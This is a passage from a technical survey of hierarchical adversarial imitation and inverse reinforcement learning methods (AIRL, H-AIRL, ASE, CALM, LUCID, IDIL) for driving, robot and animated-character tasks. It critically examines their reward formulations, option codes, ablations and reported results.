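Suppose the motorway driver steers out with probability 0.1 and the policy has learned to do the same. D is then 0.5 for both actions, so exp f must equal 0.1 for steering out and 0.9 for holding the lane. This makes f −2.30 and −0.11 respectively, whereas GAIL's discriminator would give both actions the same value. But these values of f are just the logarithms of the driver's action probabilities, so they would still reward the same behaviour after the road changed.

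To get closer to what the driver wanted, Fu and colleagues restrict f:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the candidate reward and h absorbs the shaping that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They prove that g equals the true reward, up to a constant, under these conditions:

- the true reward depends only on the state;
- the environment is deterministic;
- training reaches the optimum;
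- every pair of states is connected by a chain of links, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step.

A driver who dislikes sharp steering already violates the first condition, because that preference concerns an action.

In small random environments with 16 states, the state-only reward matched the true one. A reward that could also depend on the action did not match it, and policies trained on that reward after a change in the transition probabilities were only marginally better than random. However, the state-only restriction lowered the score on the cheetah in the original environment, from 1,840 with unrestricted AIRL to 892.

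### H-AIRL: a reward for the switch and the action

H-AIRL is the method proposed in *Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control*. It applies AIRL to the enlarged states and actions from Option-GAIL's uniqueness theorem, so the learned function becomes f(s,o′,o,a) and the discriminator is:

D = exp f(s,o′,o,a) / ( exp f(s,o′,o,a) + π_H(o|s,o′) π_L(a|s,o) )

At the optimum, f is the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability of choosing the option plus the logarithm of the probability of the action. If "follow" gives way to "overtake" with probability 0.02, and "overtake" steers out with probability 0.9, then f is −4.02 for switching and steering out. For staying in "follow" and holding the lane, with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.9, it is −0.13. The value for switching is low because the switch is rare at any given step, which doesn't mean that the driver would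 rather not overtake. H-AIRL's main algorithm doesn't restrict f to depend only on the state, so it learns this kind of reward. It also has to infer the demonstrator's options, so even the 0.02 is partly its own estimate.

### The missing entropy term

H-AIRL also adds a directed-information term. The H-AIRL paper calls Directed-Info GAIL's lower bound trivial because Sharma and colleagues leave out the entropy term H(c). Without it, the bound is at most zero. Directed information is never negative, so the inequality holds regardless of the codes.

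Whether this matters depends on what training can still change. Take two codes and compare two high-level policies. One always picks the first code, so q is certain of it, log q is 0 and the entropy is 0. The other picks either code with equal probability at each step, and q gives a calibrated 90% to the right one. Its average log q is −0.33 and its entropy is 0.69 nats per step:

| High-level policy | Without the entropy term | With the entropy term |
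|---|---|---|
| Always the same code | 0 | 0 |
| Two codes, 90% recognisable | −0.33 | 0.37 |

The objection is serious if the high-level policy is still learning, because dropping the entropy then reverses the ranking and the information term favours option collapse.

Directed-Info GAIL, however, freezes its high-level policy before this term applies, so H(c) is constant and omitting it does not affect training. While the encoder is still learning, the autoencoder's loss penalises it for concentrating on one code if the prior is uniform. The omission makes the stated bound uninformative as a measurement, but it can't explain why a policy trained under frozen codes would perform badly.

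### A bound for training both levels together

H-AIRL does train its high-level policy throughout, so it needs an entropy it can compute. The entropy of the next option given only the earlier options is hard to obtain, because it averages over every trajectory that could have accompanied them. Conditioning on the trajectory as well can only lower the entropy, and the result is simply the entropy of the high-level policy. In the notation used for Option-GAIL, the bound is:

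L_DI = Σ_t E[ H(π_H(·|s_t,o_t−1)) + log q(o_t | o_1:t−1, s_1:t+1, a_1:t) ]

The substitution changes what the term measures. H-AIRL's posterior is conditioned on the action a_t and the next state, which both come after the option o_t and depend on it, whereas Directed-Info GAIL's posterior predicts the code before the action. With an exact posterior, each term of L_DI is the information that the new action and state provide about the option just chosen. H-AIRL discards how well the earlier trajectory predicts the option, which Directed-Info GAIL was designed to maximise. Despite the shared name, H-AIRL's term is closer in purpose to InfoGAIL's, since it rewards options that visibly affect behaviour.

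The term therefore directly counters option collapse, since it can be positive only if the policy uses more than one option and those options behave differently. If the policy uses only one option, the entropy is zero and so is the term. If all options behave alike, q can't predict the option better than π_H does, so the term is at most zero.

Maximizing L_DI has the awkward side effect of favoring agents that switch options often. In the toy environment with one state and two actions, the steady agent keeps its option with probability 0.99, so its high-level policy has an entropy of 0.056 nats per step. The restless agent picks its option at random at each step, which gives an entropy of 0.69 nats. Both agents' actions reveal their options perfectly, so L_DI is about twelve times higher for the restless agent. Only the imitation reward discourages constant switching, and the balance depends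 on a weight that the user tunes.

One round of H-AIRL runs as follows.

1. Roll out both policies in the simulator.
2. Sample options for each demonstration from the posterior q.
3. Train q to predict the options in the policy's own rollouts.
4. Train the discriminator on the rollouts and the labelled demonstrations.
5. Update both policies on a weighted sum of L_DI and the imitation reward.

Sampling in step 2 avoids the bias of Option-GAIL's best-path labels. However, the paper's justification by expectation-maximisation assumes samples from the posterior given the whole recording, while the recurrent network behind q labels each step using the recording only up to the next state. When a driver's first movement is ambiguous and a later one resolves the ambiguity, q can't use the later movement to label the first.

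### What the ablation supports

H-AIRL's developers removed each addition in turn and trained every version three times. The means and standard deviations were:

| Version | Hopper | Walker | AntPusher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 3,140 ± 712 | 5,318 ± 100 | 116.0 ± 4.0 |
| H-AIRL | 3,502 ± 111 | 4,354 ± 193 | 113.9 ± 2.5 |
| Without directed information | 1,841 ± 401 | 3,951 ± 631 | 81.6 ± 39.8 |
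| GAIL in place of AIRL | 2,574 ± 920 | 3,813 ± 713 | 80.2 ± 30.3 |

H-AIRL has the highest mean and the smallest spread on every task. But with three runs, a single failure can produce a large gap. For example, two AntPusher runs at 110 and one at 25 would give a mean of 82 and a standard deviation of 40, almost exactly the figures for the version without directed information. The hopper result is the strongest evidence for the directed information term, since the difference of 1,661 points is several times the spread of either version.

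Even on the hopper, the reason for the gain is uncertain. L_DI contains an entropy bonus for the high-level policy, which encourages exploration whether or not the options become distinct. Testing a version that kept the bonus but removed q would separate their effects. According to the paper, both reduced versions also outperformed Option-GAIL and GAIL, so the policy still worked without directed information.

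### Why the results for Directed-Info GAIL conflict

In H-AIRL's tests, Directed-Info GAIL did worse than plain GAIL. Sharma and colleagues had found that the two performed about equally on the hopper and the walker, two robots used in both papers. H-AIRL's developers attribute Directed-Info GAIL's weaker result to training the two levels separately, which they say leads to a poor local optimum.

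The amount of data could account for much of the disagreement. Sharma and colleagues used 50 demonstrations for each of these robots. H-AIRL's paper describes how its demonstrators were trained but does not give the number of demonstrations used in the comparison. When Jing and colleagues froze a cloned high-level policy and trained on little data, the resulting agent scored below GAIL on both robots. Both papers' results would be consistent with a method that matches GAIL when it has plenty of data but scores lower when it has little.

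A faulty reimplementation is a less likely explanation, because H-AIRL's developers say they used the original authors' code for the baselines. The settings may still have differed. Sharma and colleagues used a different batch size and information weight for the hopper than for the walker, and they did not tune their method for AntPusher.

The comparison with H-AIRL can't isolate the cause either, because H-AIRL also changes the discriminator and the information term. A cleaner test would compare Directed-Info GAIL with its high-level policy frozen and unfrozen, on the same recordings and at several dataset sizes.

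### MH-AIRL: a task code above the options

Chen, Tamboli and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended H-AIRL to recordings of many tasks. Their method, MH-AIRL, uses unlabelled recordings to infer a code for the task, which stays fixed throughout an episode as in InfoGAIL, and a sequence of options beneath it. Having both lets it separate differences between recordings from changes within a recording, which a model with only options can confuse.

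They tested it on tasks with stages. A cheetah had to reach half its target speed, stop, and then reach the full speed. A walker had to go through similar stages with a body mass that varied between tasks, and an ant had to pass through a subgoal on the way to its goal. The kitchen task required four household operations in a given order, with 24 orders in all and demonstrations by people. Average returns over five runs were:

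| Method | Cheetah | Walker | Ant | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 377 | 400 | 1,593 | 400 |
| MH-AIRL | 293 | 358 | 1,531 | 353 |
| MH-AIRL with GAIL in place of AIRL | 211 | 269 | 1,065 | 212 |
| H-AIRL | 127 | 225 | 534 | 84 |
| Option-GAIL | −45 | 132 | 383 | 205 |
| Directed-Info GAIL | 57 | 225 | 328 | 132 |

The last three methods never receive the task code, which specifies the correct speed or goal, so their low scores are expected. Among these three, H-AIRL ties with Directed-Info GAIL on the walker and comes last in the kitchen, the only task with human demonstrations. Its clear lead in the earlier paper therefore doesn't hold in every setting.

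In a simpler environment, where the demonstrator moved only horizontally or vertically towards 100 different goals, MH-AIRL learned four options, one for each direction. Chen and colleagues then used these options as the starting point for reinforcement learning in two new mazes with sparse rewards. The options sped up learning considerably, which is evidence that the skills are reusable. The new mazes had their own reward, so the experiment did not test the reward that MH-AIRL had learned.

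### Do the learned rewards describe the demonstrator's aims?

The H-AIRL and MH-AIRL experiments measure returns and the reuse of skills. They do not compare an option's learned reward with a known true one, or train a new policy on that reward after the environment changes. Fu and colleagues ran both tests for ordinary AIRL. The H-AIRL and MH-AIRL results therefore show only that option-dependent rewards are useful as training signals.

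The theory also supports goal switching less than the phrase "a reward for each option" suggests. *oIRL* (2020) combines AIRL with a separate state-only reward for each option. According to its convergence analysis, each option's reward equals the same true reward plus a constant specific to that option. If so, "follow" and "overtake" share the same goal and differ only in behaviour. The constants can still distort the choice of option, because an agent collects them at every step and would favour the option with the largest constant.

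In an appendix, Chen and colleagues propose a state-only version of H-AIRL whose reward depends on the state and the previous option. In principle, this avoids the separate constants. An agent that can choose any option in any state can reach every option in one step, so the enlarged states are linked whenever the original ones are, and a single constant applies to all of them. If the driver has one aim throughout, the correct reward then does not depend on the option. A reward that varied with the option could indicate a change of aim, if the inferred options were the driver's own.

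*oIRL* tested how well its trained policies transferred, but it did not train them further on the learned rewards, so these tests did not evaluate the rewards themselves. On an ant with one shortened leg, the policy with four options scored 167.1, compared with 134.3 for AIRL and 335.4 for an agent trained on the true reward. When all the legs were doubled in length, no imitator did well. The policy with four options scored −1.7 and AIRL scored −11.6, compared with 142.9 for the agent trained on the true reward. The gains were clearer when the long-legged ant had to push a block out of its way, a task with separate stages. There, the policy with four options scored 0.55 and AIRL scored 0.02. Options made the policies more robust in most of these tests.

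Some recent work specifies the option rewards in advance. *Discovering Temporal Structure* defines an option reward as a signal internal to the option, distinct from the environment's reward, so it need not reflect what a demonstrator values. In the experiments of *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026), the designers supply a reward for each option, and a controller that maximises the task reward chooses which option to run and for how long, from 1 to 128 steps. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) derives separate rewards for the two levels of the hierarchy from verbal specifications. *SPLASH!* (2025) still learns a reward from hierarchical demonstrations, including poor ones, but it uses rankings and requires the reward to give the better of two trajectories the higher total.

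## Adversarial skill embeddings: changing skills in simulated characters and humanoid robots

Computer animators want characters that run, turn and fight convincingly under simulated physics, and they have large collections of motion-capture clips for the characters to imitate. The clips record how a body moved but not the motor commands needed to reproduce the movement in simulation, and they often lack labels. *AMP* (2021) trained characters on mixed collections of such clips with a discriminator and no latent code, but it needed a new policy for every task and was susceptible to mode collapse. Adversarial skill embeddings (*ASE*; Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2022) added a latent code so that one low-level policy could serve many tasks.

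### A continuous code on a sphere

ASE's code z is a vector of 64 numbers scaled to length 1, so each code is a point on a sphere. During training, ASE draws codes uniformly from this sphere. If the code were unbounded, a later controller could choose values far from those used in training, and the character might move unnaturally.

The low-level policy π(a|s,z) chooses an action 30 times per second and receives the reward:

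r = −log(1 − D(s,s′)) + β log q(z|s,s′)

The discriminator D compares pairs of successive states with pairs from the clips, and here a high output means that a pair looks like the clips. D doesn't take the demonstrator's actions as input, so motion capture is enough. The encoder q is a code posterior, and its term is InfoGAIL's mutual-information bound applied to a continuous code.

The encoder outputs a guess that is also a point on the sphere. With ASE's settings, log q equals the cosine of the angle between the guess and the true code, plus a constant. Without the constant, a perfect guess adds 0.5 to the reward at that step, a guess 60 degrees off adds 0.25, and a guess at a right angle adds nothing. In 64 dimensions, two random points are nearly at right angles, so behaviour that carries no information about the code adds about zero.

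Peng and colleagues trained a humanoid with a sword and shield on 187 clips totaling about half an hour of walking, running and fighting. Training took ten billion steps, or roughly ten years of simulated time, and ran for ten days on one graphics processor.

### Why the code changes during an episode

A policy trained with one code per episode may continue the behaviour that the first code selected and ignore any later code. Suppose one code stands for running and another for swinging a sword. If the code never changes during a rollout, the policy trains on running postures only with the running code, so it never learns what to do when the code changes mid-stride. The character's momentum also indicates which behaviour is under way, so the policy can continue it without using the code.

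Peng and colleagues therefore hold each code for 1 to 150 steps, or up to five seconds, and then draw a new one at random. If the holding times are evenly spread, a 300-step episode contains four or five codes. The encoder's reward depends on the current code, so a character that keeps running after the code changes loses reward at every step until its behaviour changes too.

The character can go from a run into a sword swing even if no clip contains that transition, because the discriminator scores only two successive states at a time and each small step only has to resemble a step in some clip. The same limitation allowed a plain GAIL agent in the InfoGAIL experiments to pass a car on the right and then swerve left. Animators welcome such new combinations, but they make the learned policy a poor guide to how the demonstrator moved between behaviours.

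Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea without a discriminator in *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do*. They started some of a football-playing humanoid's training episodes from states in which a different skill had just ended. Kicking straight after dribbling then succeeded in 87.5% of simulated trials, compared with 78.0% without this training. From standard starting positions, kicking improved by only about one percentage point. However, the robot became worse at stopping an incoming ball, whichever skill came before.

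### The diversity term and the clips that go missing

ASE also penalises a policy that acts alike under different codes. The penalty applies directly to the policy network and is not part of the reward:

0.01 · E[ ( KL(π(·|s,z₁) ‖ π(·|s,z₂)) / D_z(z₁,z₂) − 1 )² ], where D_z = (1 − z₁·z₂)/2

The distance D_z is 0 for identical codes, 1 for opposite ones and about 0.5 for a random pair. The penalty is zero when the two action distributions differ by exactly this distance. For a typical pair, this means the average actions must be one standard deviation of the policy's noise apart. This requirement is small, but it applies in every state, even where the two behaviours should be the same.

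Peng and colleagues generated 1,000 trajectories from random codes to see which clips the policy reproduced. They matched each pair of successive states to the closest pair in the dataset and assigned the trajectory to the clip with the most matches. ASE covered the clips fairly evenly. Without the encoder's reward and the diversity term, a large share of the trajectories matched one clip of a person standing idle. The results cover only the 50 most frequently matched clips out of 187, so they do not show how many clips were never matched. The procedure also assigns every trajectory to some clip, even when the two look little alike.

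A second test switched from one random code to another partway through each trajectory. ASE produced about 10% of the possible transitions between clips, and removing the encoder's reward or the diversity term drastically reduced that number. The 10% may understate what the policy can do, because about 1,000 trajectories can show at most about 1,000 of the 2,500 possible transitions between 50 clips.

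The two terms had very different effects on later tasks. The scores below run from 0 to 1:

| Task | Neither term | Diversity only | Encoder's reward only | ASE | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch a point with the sword | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Move at a set speed | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Walk one way, face another | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
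| Go to a location | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Knock over a target | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

Most of the gain comes from the encoder's reward, and the diversity term adds little once that reward is present. Policies trained from scratch usually scored highest, but often by moving in unnatural, frantic ways.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that ASE still can't reproduce the full variety of a large dataset. In *CALM*, Tessler, Kasten and colleagues (2023) roughly measure this shortfall. They trained a classifier to recognise which of 160 clips a motion came from and computed an Inception score, which is high when the generated motions are both recognisable and varied. ASE scored 18.6 out of a maximum of 160, the same as a policy that reproduced about 19 clips equally often and perfectly recognisably. Many clips probably resemble each other, so even the recordings might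 score below 160.

They also found that a given ASE code does not reliably produce the same motion. Their method, CALM, encodes a two-second piece of a clip and, like Wang and colleagues' method, gives the code to the discriminator as well as to the policy. *PADL* (2023) uses the same approach and also trains the discriminator to reject motions from the wrong clip. Human raters judged that CALM produced the requested motion 78% of the time, compared with 35% for ASE. CALM's Inception score of 19.8 was only slightly higher than ASE's, so the large gain was in control rather than variety. Some collapse remained, and when asked to stand idle, the character could drift slowly across the floor.

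A policy can also leave out part of a single movement. In *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2025) describe adversarially trained robots that repeated one part of a walking cycle when the demonstrations fitted the task poorly. Adding mirror images of the movements to the training data reduced the problem.

### A switching rule learned for the task

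After training the low-level policy, ASE freezes it and trains a high-level policy for each new task. This policy receives the character's state and a goal, such as the position of a target, and outputs a new code six times per second. It learns from a reward that the user writes, with no further motion data.

The high-level policy draws a point from a Gaussian and scales it to length 1. At the start of training, the Gaussian is centred near the origin, so every direction is about equally likely and the character tries a wide range of skills. Moving the centre away from the origin makes the policy choose mostly from a few directions.

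The reward also includes a term from the old discriminator, weighted at 0.1, while the task reward is weighted at 0.9. A fixed discriminator is usually a poor reward because a new policy can learn to exploit its errors. Peng and colleagues found that this was largely not a problem here, because the frozen low-level policy already restricts how the character can move.

In the target task, the reward depends only on how far the target has tipped over. The character learned to run up to the target, swing its sword and then stand idle. It learned this sequence from the task's reward rather than from any demonstrator's decision about when to stop running. Option-GAIL instead infers from each recording when the demonstrator changed option and trains its high-level policy on the result. ASE's first stage has no switching rule to recover either, because the codes change at random regardless of what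 the character is doing.

If someone trained ASE on the motorway recordings, the low-level policy could learn to follow a car and to pull out. The new reward would then determine whether the driver waits for a large gap or squeezes into a small one. This helps an animator who wants to reuse the skills in a new game, but it discards the information that someone studying the driver would want.

A continuous code also has no natural boundaries between behaviours. When Tessler and colleagues moved gradually from CALM's code for sprinting to its code for crouching still, the character slowed down and lowered its body while continuing to walk. But with a continuous code, the user does not have to choose the number of modes, and the high-level policy can make fine adjustments. For example, ASE's character kept the tip of its sword within about nine centimetres of a target on average.

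Some of the character's behaviours do not appear in the clips. For example, Peng and colleagues started 10% of training episodes with the character fallen on the ground, and it learned to get up. It recovered from every fall in 500 trials. A code, or part of what a code does, can therefore be useful without matching a mode of the demonstrator.

### Six gaits and a discrete code

A discrete code makes it much easier to check which skills a policy has learned. In *Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions*, Li, Blaes and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot, Solo 8, on mixed recordings of six movements: crawling, walking, trotting, leaping, waving and stilt-walking. Each movement came from a separate policy, so the researchers knew the true labels, but they withheld them during training. They cut the recordings into eight-step pieces.

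Their method, CASSI, combines a discriminator with a reward for behaviour that identifies the code. It also adds an exploration bonus, because early in training all codes produce similar movements and the code posterior cannot learn to distinguish the codes. CASSI trains several copies of the posterior and gives the bonus where their predictions differ, which draws the robot towards movements it has rarely tried.

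With six codes, each code produced a different movement. Without the reward for identifying the code, the policy produced the same pattern for every code. The code posterior also classified eight-step pieces of the demonstrations with an error of 0.016%. Spectral clustering, which groups similar recordings without a policy, had an error of 70.2% on pieces of that length and needed complete 120-step trajectories to approach the posterior's accuracy.

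This is stronger evidence that the codes recover modes than ASE's clip matching, because it compares the codes with known labels. The test conditions were favourable, though, with six distinct movements, the same number of recordings of each, and one code per movement. When Li, Blaes and colleagues used more or fewer than six codes in a version that also had to follow a speed command, some codes produced blends of several movements. They call these blends novel skills. The robot still followed the command well, but the demonstrators never performed the blends.

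CASSI keeps its code fixed during each training episode, but when the researchers changed the code partway through a trial on the real robot, the gait changed too. This seems to contradict Peng and colleagues' argument for changing codes during training. However, moving between a few gaits may be easier than going from a run into a sword swing, and the researchers showed successful sequences without measuring how often a change fails. CASSI also did not learn when to switch, because each recording contained only one movement and the data therefore had no switching rule to learn.

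### From animated characters to robots

*Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (Stępień, Kourdis and colleagues, 2025) adapted ASE to robots that have to walk to a point and then touch it. The robots were a simulated H1 humanoid, which reached with its right hand, and a four-legged Solo12, which reached with its front right foot. The demonstrations were 120 walking recordings and 20 reaching recordings, each ten seconds long. None showed a robot walking and then reaching.

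They made two changes to ASE. A diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from data, replaced the discriminator. Given two successive states, it tries to remove added noise once under the label "demonstration" and once under the label "policy", and the reward is higher when the first attempt works better. The other change limits how hard the feet may hit the ground, by randomly cutting off future reward when the robot exceeds the limit. The average distances from the target, in centimetres, were:

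| Version | H1, simulated | Solo12, simulated | Solo12 with dog motions, simulated | Solo12, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASE | 14.4 | 3.5 | 20.0 | 7.3 |
| Diffusion discriminator | 7.5 | 2.7 | 9.7 | 5.6 |
| Force limit | 11.5 | 3.5 | 26.6 | 9.0 |
| Both | 10.2 | 2.5 | 11.9 | 5.6 |

In simulation, fewer than 1% of episodes ended in a fall. The real Solo12 fell once in 80 trials and switched from walking to reaching by itself, so ASE's approach can work outside animation. But the results are less reliable than the table suggests. The simulated scores come from the best of five training runs, and most H1 runs with the diffusion discriminator never learned to switch between the two motions. On the real robot, plain ASE moved so aggressively that the motors sometimes shut down, and the researchers repeated those trials. Policies trained on the movements of real dogs worked in simulation, but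 none could keep the real robot balanced.

ASE did badly in Shao and colleagues' football tests on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. It never succeeded at kicking or dribbling, stopped the ball in 49% of trials and followed movement commands in 59%. A policy trained without any human motion data kicked successfully in 94% of trials. Kicking requires precise contact with a ball, which may be hard to achieve by choosing among codes learned from body movements alone. However, ASE also did poorly at following movement commands, although steering a walking character was one of its strengths in the original paper, so the low-level policy in this comparison was probably poor.

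Shao and colleagues' own system learns its code without a discriminator, by compressing a policy that tracks recorded football movements. It succeeded in 97% of kicks and 90% of dribbling trials in simulation, and also ran on the real robot. The user has to specify which of the four skills to perform, so the system doesn't discover skills or decide when to change them.

### LUCID: one anchor for each named skill

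*LUCID*, a two-stage humanoid method, fixes the meaning of the codes in advance. With N named skills, the first N numbers of the code are the current skill's anchor, with a 1 for that skill and 0 for the others. The remaining numbers are random, which allows variation within the skill. The whole vector is then scaled to length 1.

For instance, if the random part has length 0.5 before scaling, two codes for the same skill with unrelated variation are about 37 degrees apart, and two codes for different skills are 90 degrees apart. ASE's codes cover the sphere evenly, so they don't form such groups. According to *Learning Uniformly Distributed Embedding Clusters of Stylistic Skills for Physically Simulated Characters* (2024), an earlier variant called c-ASE separated skills by giving each its own sphere and an extra label.

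The experiments used a simulated humanoid that had to move several objects in order. Its five skills were walking, fetching an object, transporting it, releasing it and moving on to the next. While the low-level policy trains, a hand-written rule determines the phase of the task from the state and the goal, then supplies the matching anchor. *LUCID* therefore drops ASE's encoder and diversity term. The low-level policy also receives a reward for progress on the task, so it learns to carry objects as well as to look natural.

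The high-level policy then learns to choose a skill about every two-thirds of a second. It trains mostly on predictions from a learned model of how each skill changes the scene. The phase rule also guides its choices at first, but this influence fades to zero during training. With two objects, the robot placed both correctly in 73.4% of trials on layouts from training and 68.4% on new ones. The best competing system achieved 39.8% and 37.0%, even though the researchers moved its humanoid into a favourable position between objects. With five objects, *LUCID* completed the whole sequence in 21% of trials.

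When an unstructured code replaced the anchors, success with two objects fell from 74.2% to zero. With or without anchors, a classifier could usually identify from the robot's movements which of five commands it had received. But three of the five anchored commands made the robot lift an object and keep it up, and none of the unstructured ones did. ASE's encoder rewards recognisable behaviour, which was not enough here to make the skills useful. However, removing the anchors probably also disables the phase rule, which then has nothing to select, so the comparison doesn't show whether the arrangement of the codes or their link to the phases matters more.

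Because it relies on the phase rule, *LUCID* does not discover skills without supervision. Someone has to name the skills and write a rule that recognises each phase. This is feasible for carrying boxes but harder for driving, where no sensor measures a driver's decision to overtake. The high-level policy can learn to change skills at different moments from the rule, but it can't add a sixth skill. If the demonstrators had two ways of lifting a box, both would fall under the same anchor, and the random part of the code would have to separate them. Without the encoder or the diversity term, training does not reward this separation.

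## IDIL: testing inferred intents against known ones

Most of the results so far are returns, and a high return doesn't show that a method has found the demonstrator's modes. Suppose a person carries three boxes to a truck and takes them in a different order each time. A policy that always uses the same order can finish just as quickly, and so get the same return, while reproducing only one of the six possible orders.

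A low return is also hard to interpret. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) describes tests in the game Craftax in which each discovered skill gets its own cloned policy. With only 50 episodes of recorded actions to clone from, the return collapsed even for the true skills and hierarchy, because the cloned policies were too poor to complete the task.

A more direct test measures how often the option a method infers at each step matches what the demonstrator was trying to do. This requires recordings in which the demonstrator's aim at each step is known. Seo and Unhelkar ran this test in *IDIL*, which introduces a method of the same name. They call an option an intent.

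### Two matching problems instead of one

IDIL keeps Option-GAIL's alternation between labelling the recordings with the most probable intents and updating the policies. Option-GAIL matches the state, action, option and previous option all at once. IDIL matches two smaller occupancy measures instead:

- ρ(s,a,o), which counts how often the agent takes action a in state s under intent o;
- ρ(s,o,o′), which counts how often the agent has intent o in state s after intent o′.

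Seo and Unhelkar prove that two agents agree on both these measures if and only if they agree on the full measure ρ(s,a,o,o′). This holds because ρ(s,a,o) determines the low-level policy, ρ(s,o,o′) determines the high-level policy, and the two policies together determine the full measure.

Neither measure alone is enough to distinguish all agents. The steady and restless agents from the Option-GAIL section have the same ρ(s,a,o) but differ in ρ(s,o,o′) because the steady agent rarely changes its intent. A third agent might keep its intents as long as the steady one but choose each action by coin toss. It would match the steady agent on ρ(s,o,o′) but differ on ρ(s,a,o).

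### One function in place of a discriminator

Each half is an ordinary imitation problem once the state includes the intent, as in Option-GAIL's policy updates. Seo and Unhelkar solve both halves with the method from *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021).

IQ-Learn trains a single function Q(s,a), which estimates the long-term value of taking action a in state s. This function determines both a policy and a reward:

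π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ_b exp Q(s,b)

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)], where V(s) = log Σ_b exp Q(s,b)

Suppose Q is 2 for holding the lane and 0 for steering out. The policy then holds the lane with probability 0.88. If both actions lead to states with V = 2 and the discount factor is 0.9, the reward is 0.2 for holding the lane and −1.8 for steering out.

GAIL needs a contest because its reward and its policy are separate networks. In IQ-Learn, changing Q changes both, so training only has to maximise one quantity:

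max over Q of { E_πE[φ(Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s′)])] − (1 − γ) E[V(s_0)] }

The first term raises the reward of the demonstrator's actions. The second limits the value of the starting states s_0, which prevents Q from rising everywhere. The function φ determines which distance between occupancy measures the training reduces. Garg and colleagues prove that the objective is concave when the states and actions are finite, so it has a single maximum. Their proof assumes a separate value of Q for each state-action pair and a fixed set of demonstrations. IDIL uses neural networks and keeps relabelling its demonstrations, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

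### What the convergence result requires

When the halves are solved separately, progress on one can undo progress on the other. Changing the low-level policy, for instance, changes which states the agent visits and therefore how often each change of intent occurs. Seo and Unhelkar prove that the full divergence never increases from one round to the next if each policy update is sufficiently small and three estimates of the demonstrator's full occupancy measure approximately agree.

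One of the three estimates comes from the inferred labels. The other two replace part of the labelled data with the learner's own policies, so all three match when those policies already fit the labelled recordings well. The guarantee is therefore most useful near a solution. Even there, it covers only convergence to a local optimum of an objective that depends on the inferred labels, and the intents at that optimum may not be the demonstrator's. In practice, Seo and Unhelkar use small learning rates and relabel the recordings after every 200 updates.

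### Landmarks, boxes and a robot partner

In the first set of tests, a simulated agent visits between two and five landmarks in any order. A hand-written program picks an unvisited landmark and steers the agent toward it, so the true intent is known at every step. The state contains only the agent's position, so the right direction at a given point depends on the intent, much as it depended on the current circle in Circle-World.

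The state also doesn't record which landmarks the agent has already visited. The previous intent supplies this information when there are two landmarks but not when there are three or more, so in the latter case the demonstrator doesn't fit the option model exactly. This may limit how well any of the hierarchical methods perform.

In a second task, a program moves three boxes to a truck on a 7 by 7 grid. It has four possible intents, one for each box and one for the truck. Seo and Unhelkar generated 100 demonstrations for each of these tasks and used half for training.

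The third task uses recordings from Seo and Unhelkar (2022), *Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning of Team Policies from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, in which 33 participants moved boxes with a simulated robot partner. Lifting each box required both the participant and the robot. The 66 recordings lasted 68 steps on average, and *IDIL* used 44 for training and 22 for testing. IDIL learns only the person's behaviour and treats the robot as part of the environment.

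The participants reported their intents by selecting a destination on the screen. The program prompted them to do so every five steps and whenever a box changed state, and they could also update their choice at any time. They could pick up or drop a box only at the selected destination. This rule keeps the reports close to the behaviour, but it may also make people more deliberate than usual.

### How often the inferred intent was right

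Each method received the true intents for 20% of the training recordings, which is ten of the 50 synthetic ones and about nine of the 44 human ones. IDIL-J in the table is a variant that applies IQ-Learn to the full matching problem without splitting it. The figures are the share of time steps in the test recordings for which the method inferred the right intent:

| Task | Chance | Option-GAIL | IDIL-J | IDIL |
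|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three landmarks | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Five landmarks | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Boxes, program | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Boxes, human with robot | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

IDIL did best on every task, and its landmark results are strong. Its result on the human recordings is less impressive than the comparison with chance suggests, because much of a person's intent follows from whether they are holding a box. If participants carried a box for half their steps, a program that guessed "truck" during those steps and a random box otherwise would be right about 67% of the time.

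In a similar result from the 2022 paper, for simulated teams on this task, a decoder given the true rule for changing intents, but treating all actions as equally likely, was right 71% of the time. That paper also introduced an older method, Bayesian Team Imitation Learner (BTIL), which was right on about 80% of steps in the human recordings with the same share of labels. The comparison with IDIL isn't exact, because BTIL models both teammates and the random baseline in its test was right 28% of the time. Still, IDIL's 60% is much lower, and *IDIL* does not report the gap.

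BTIL stores separate probabilities for each state and intent, which is possible only in small discrete tasks. During training, it averages over the possible sequences of intents, whereas IDIL and Option-GAIL keep only the most probable one. Either difference could explain BTIL's higher accuracy.

Because of the labels, this tests partly supervised inference rather than discovery from unlabelled recordings. Seo and Unhelkar use them because a model trained without labels does not show which of its intents corresponds to which of the demonstrator's. But adjusted mutual information, which Kuefler and Kochenderfer used for driving styles, compares two groupings without needing their names to match, so it could have measured recovery without these labels.

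*IDIL* also doesn't report the accuracy of a model trained only on the labelled recordings. In the 2022 tests with simulated teams, BTIL's error with 20 labelled recordings was 0.31 for one agent and 0.35 for the other. Adding 180 unlabelled recordings reduced these errors only to 0.30 and 0.33. The unlabelled recordings helped much more on a second task, where the errors fell from 0.54 to 0.42 and from 0.48 to 0.36.

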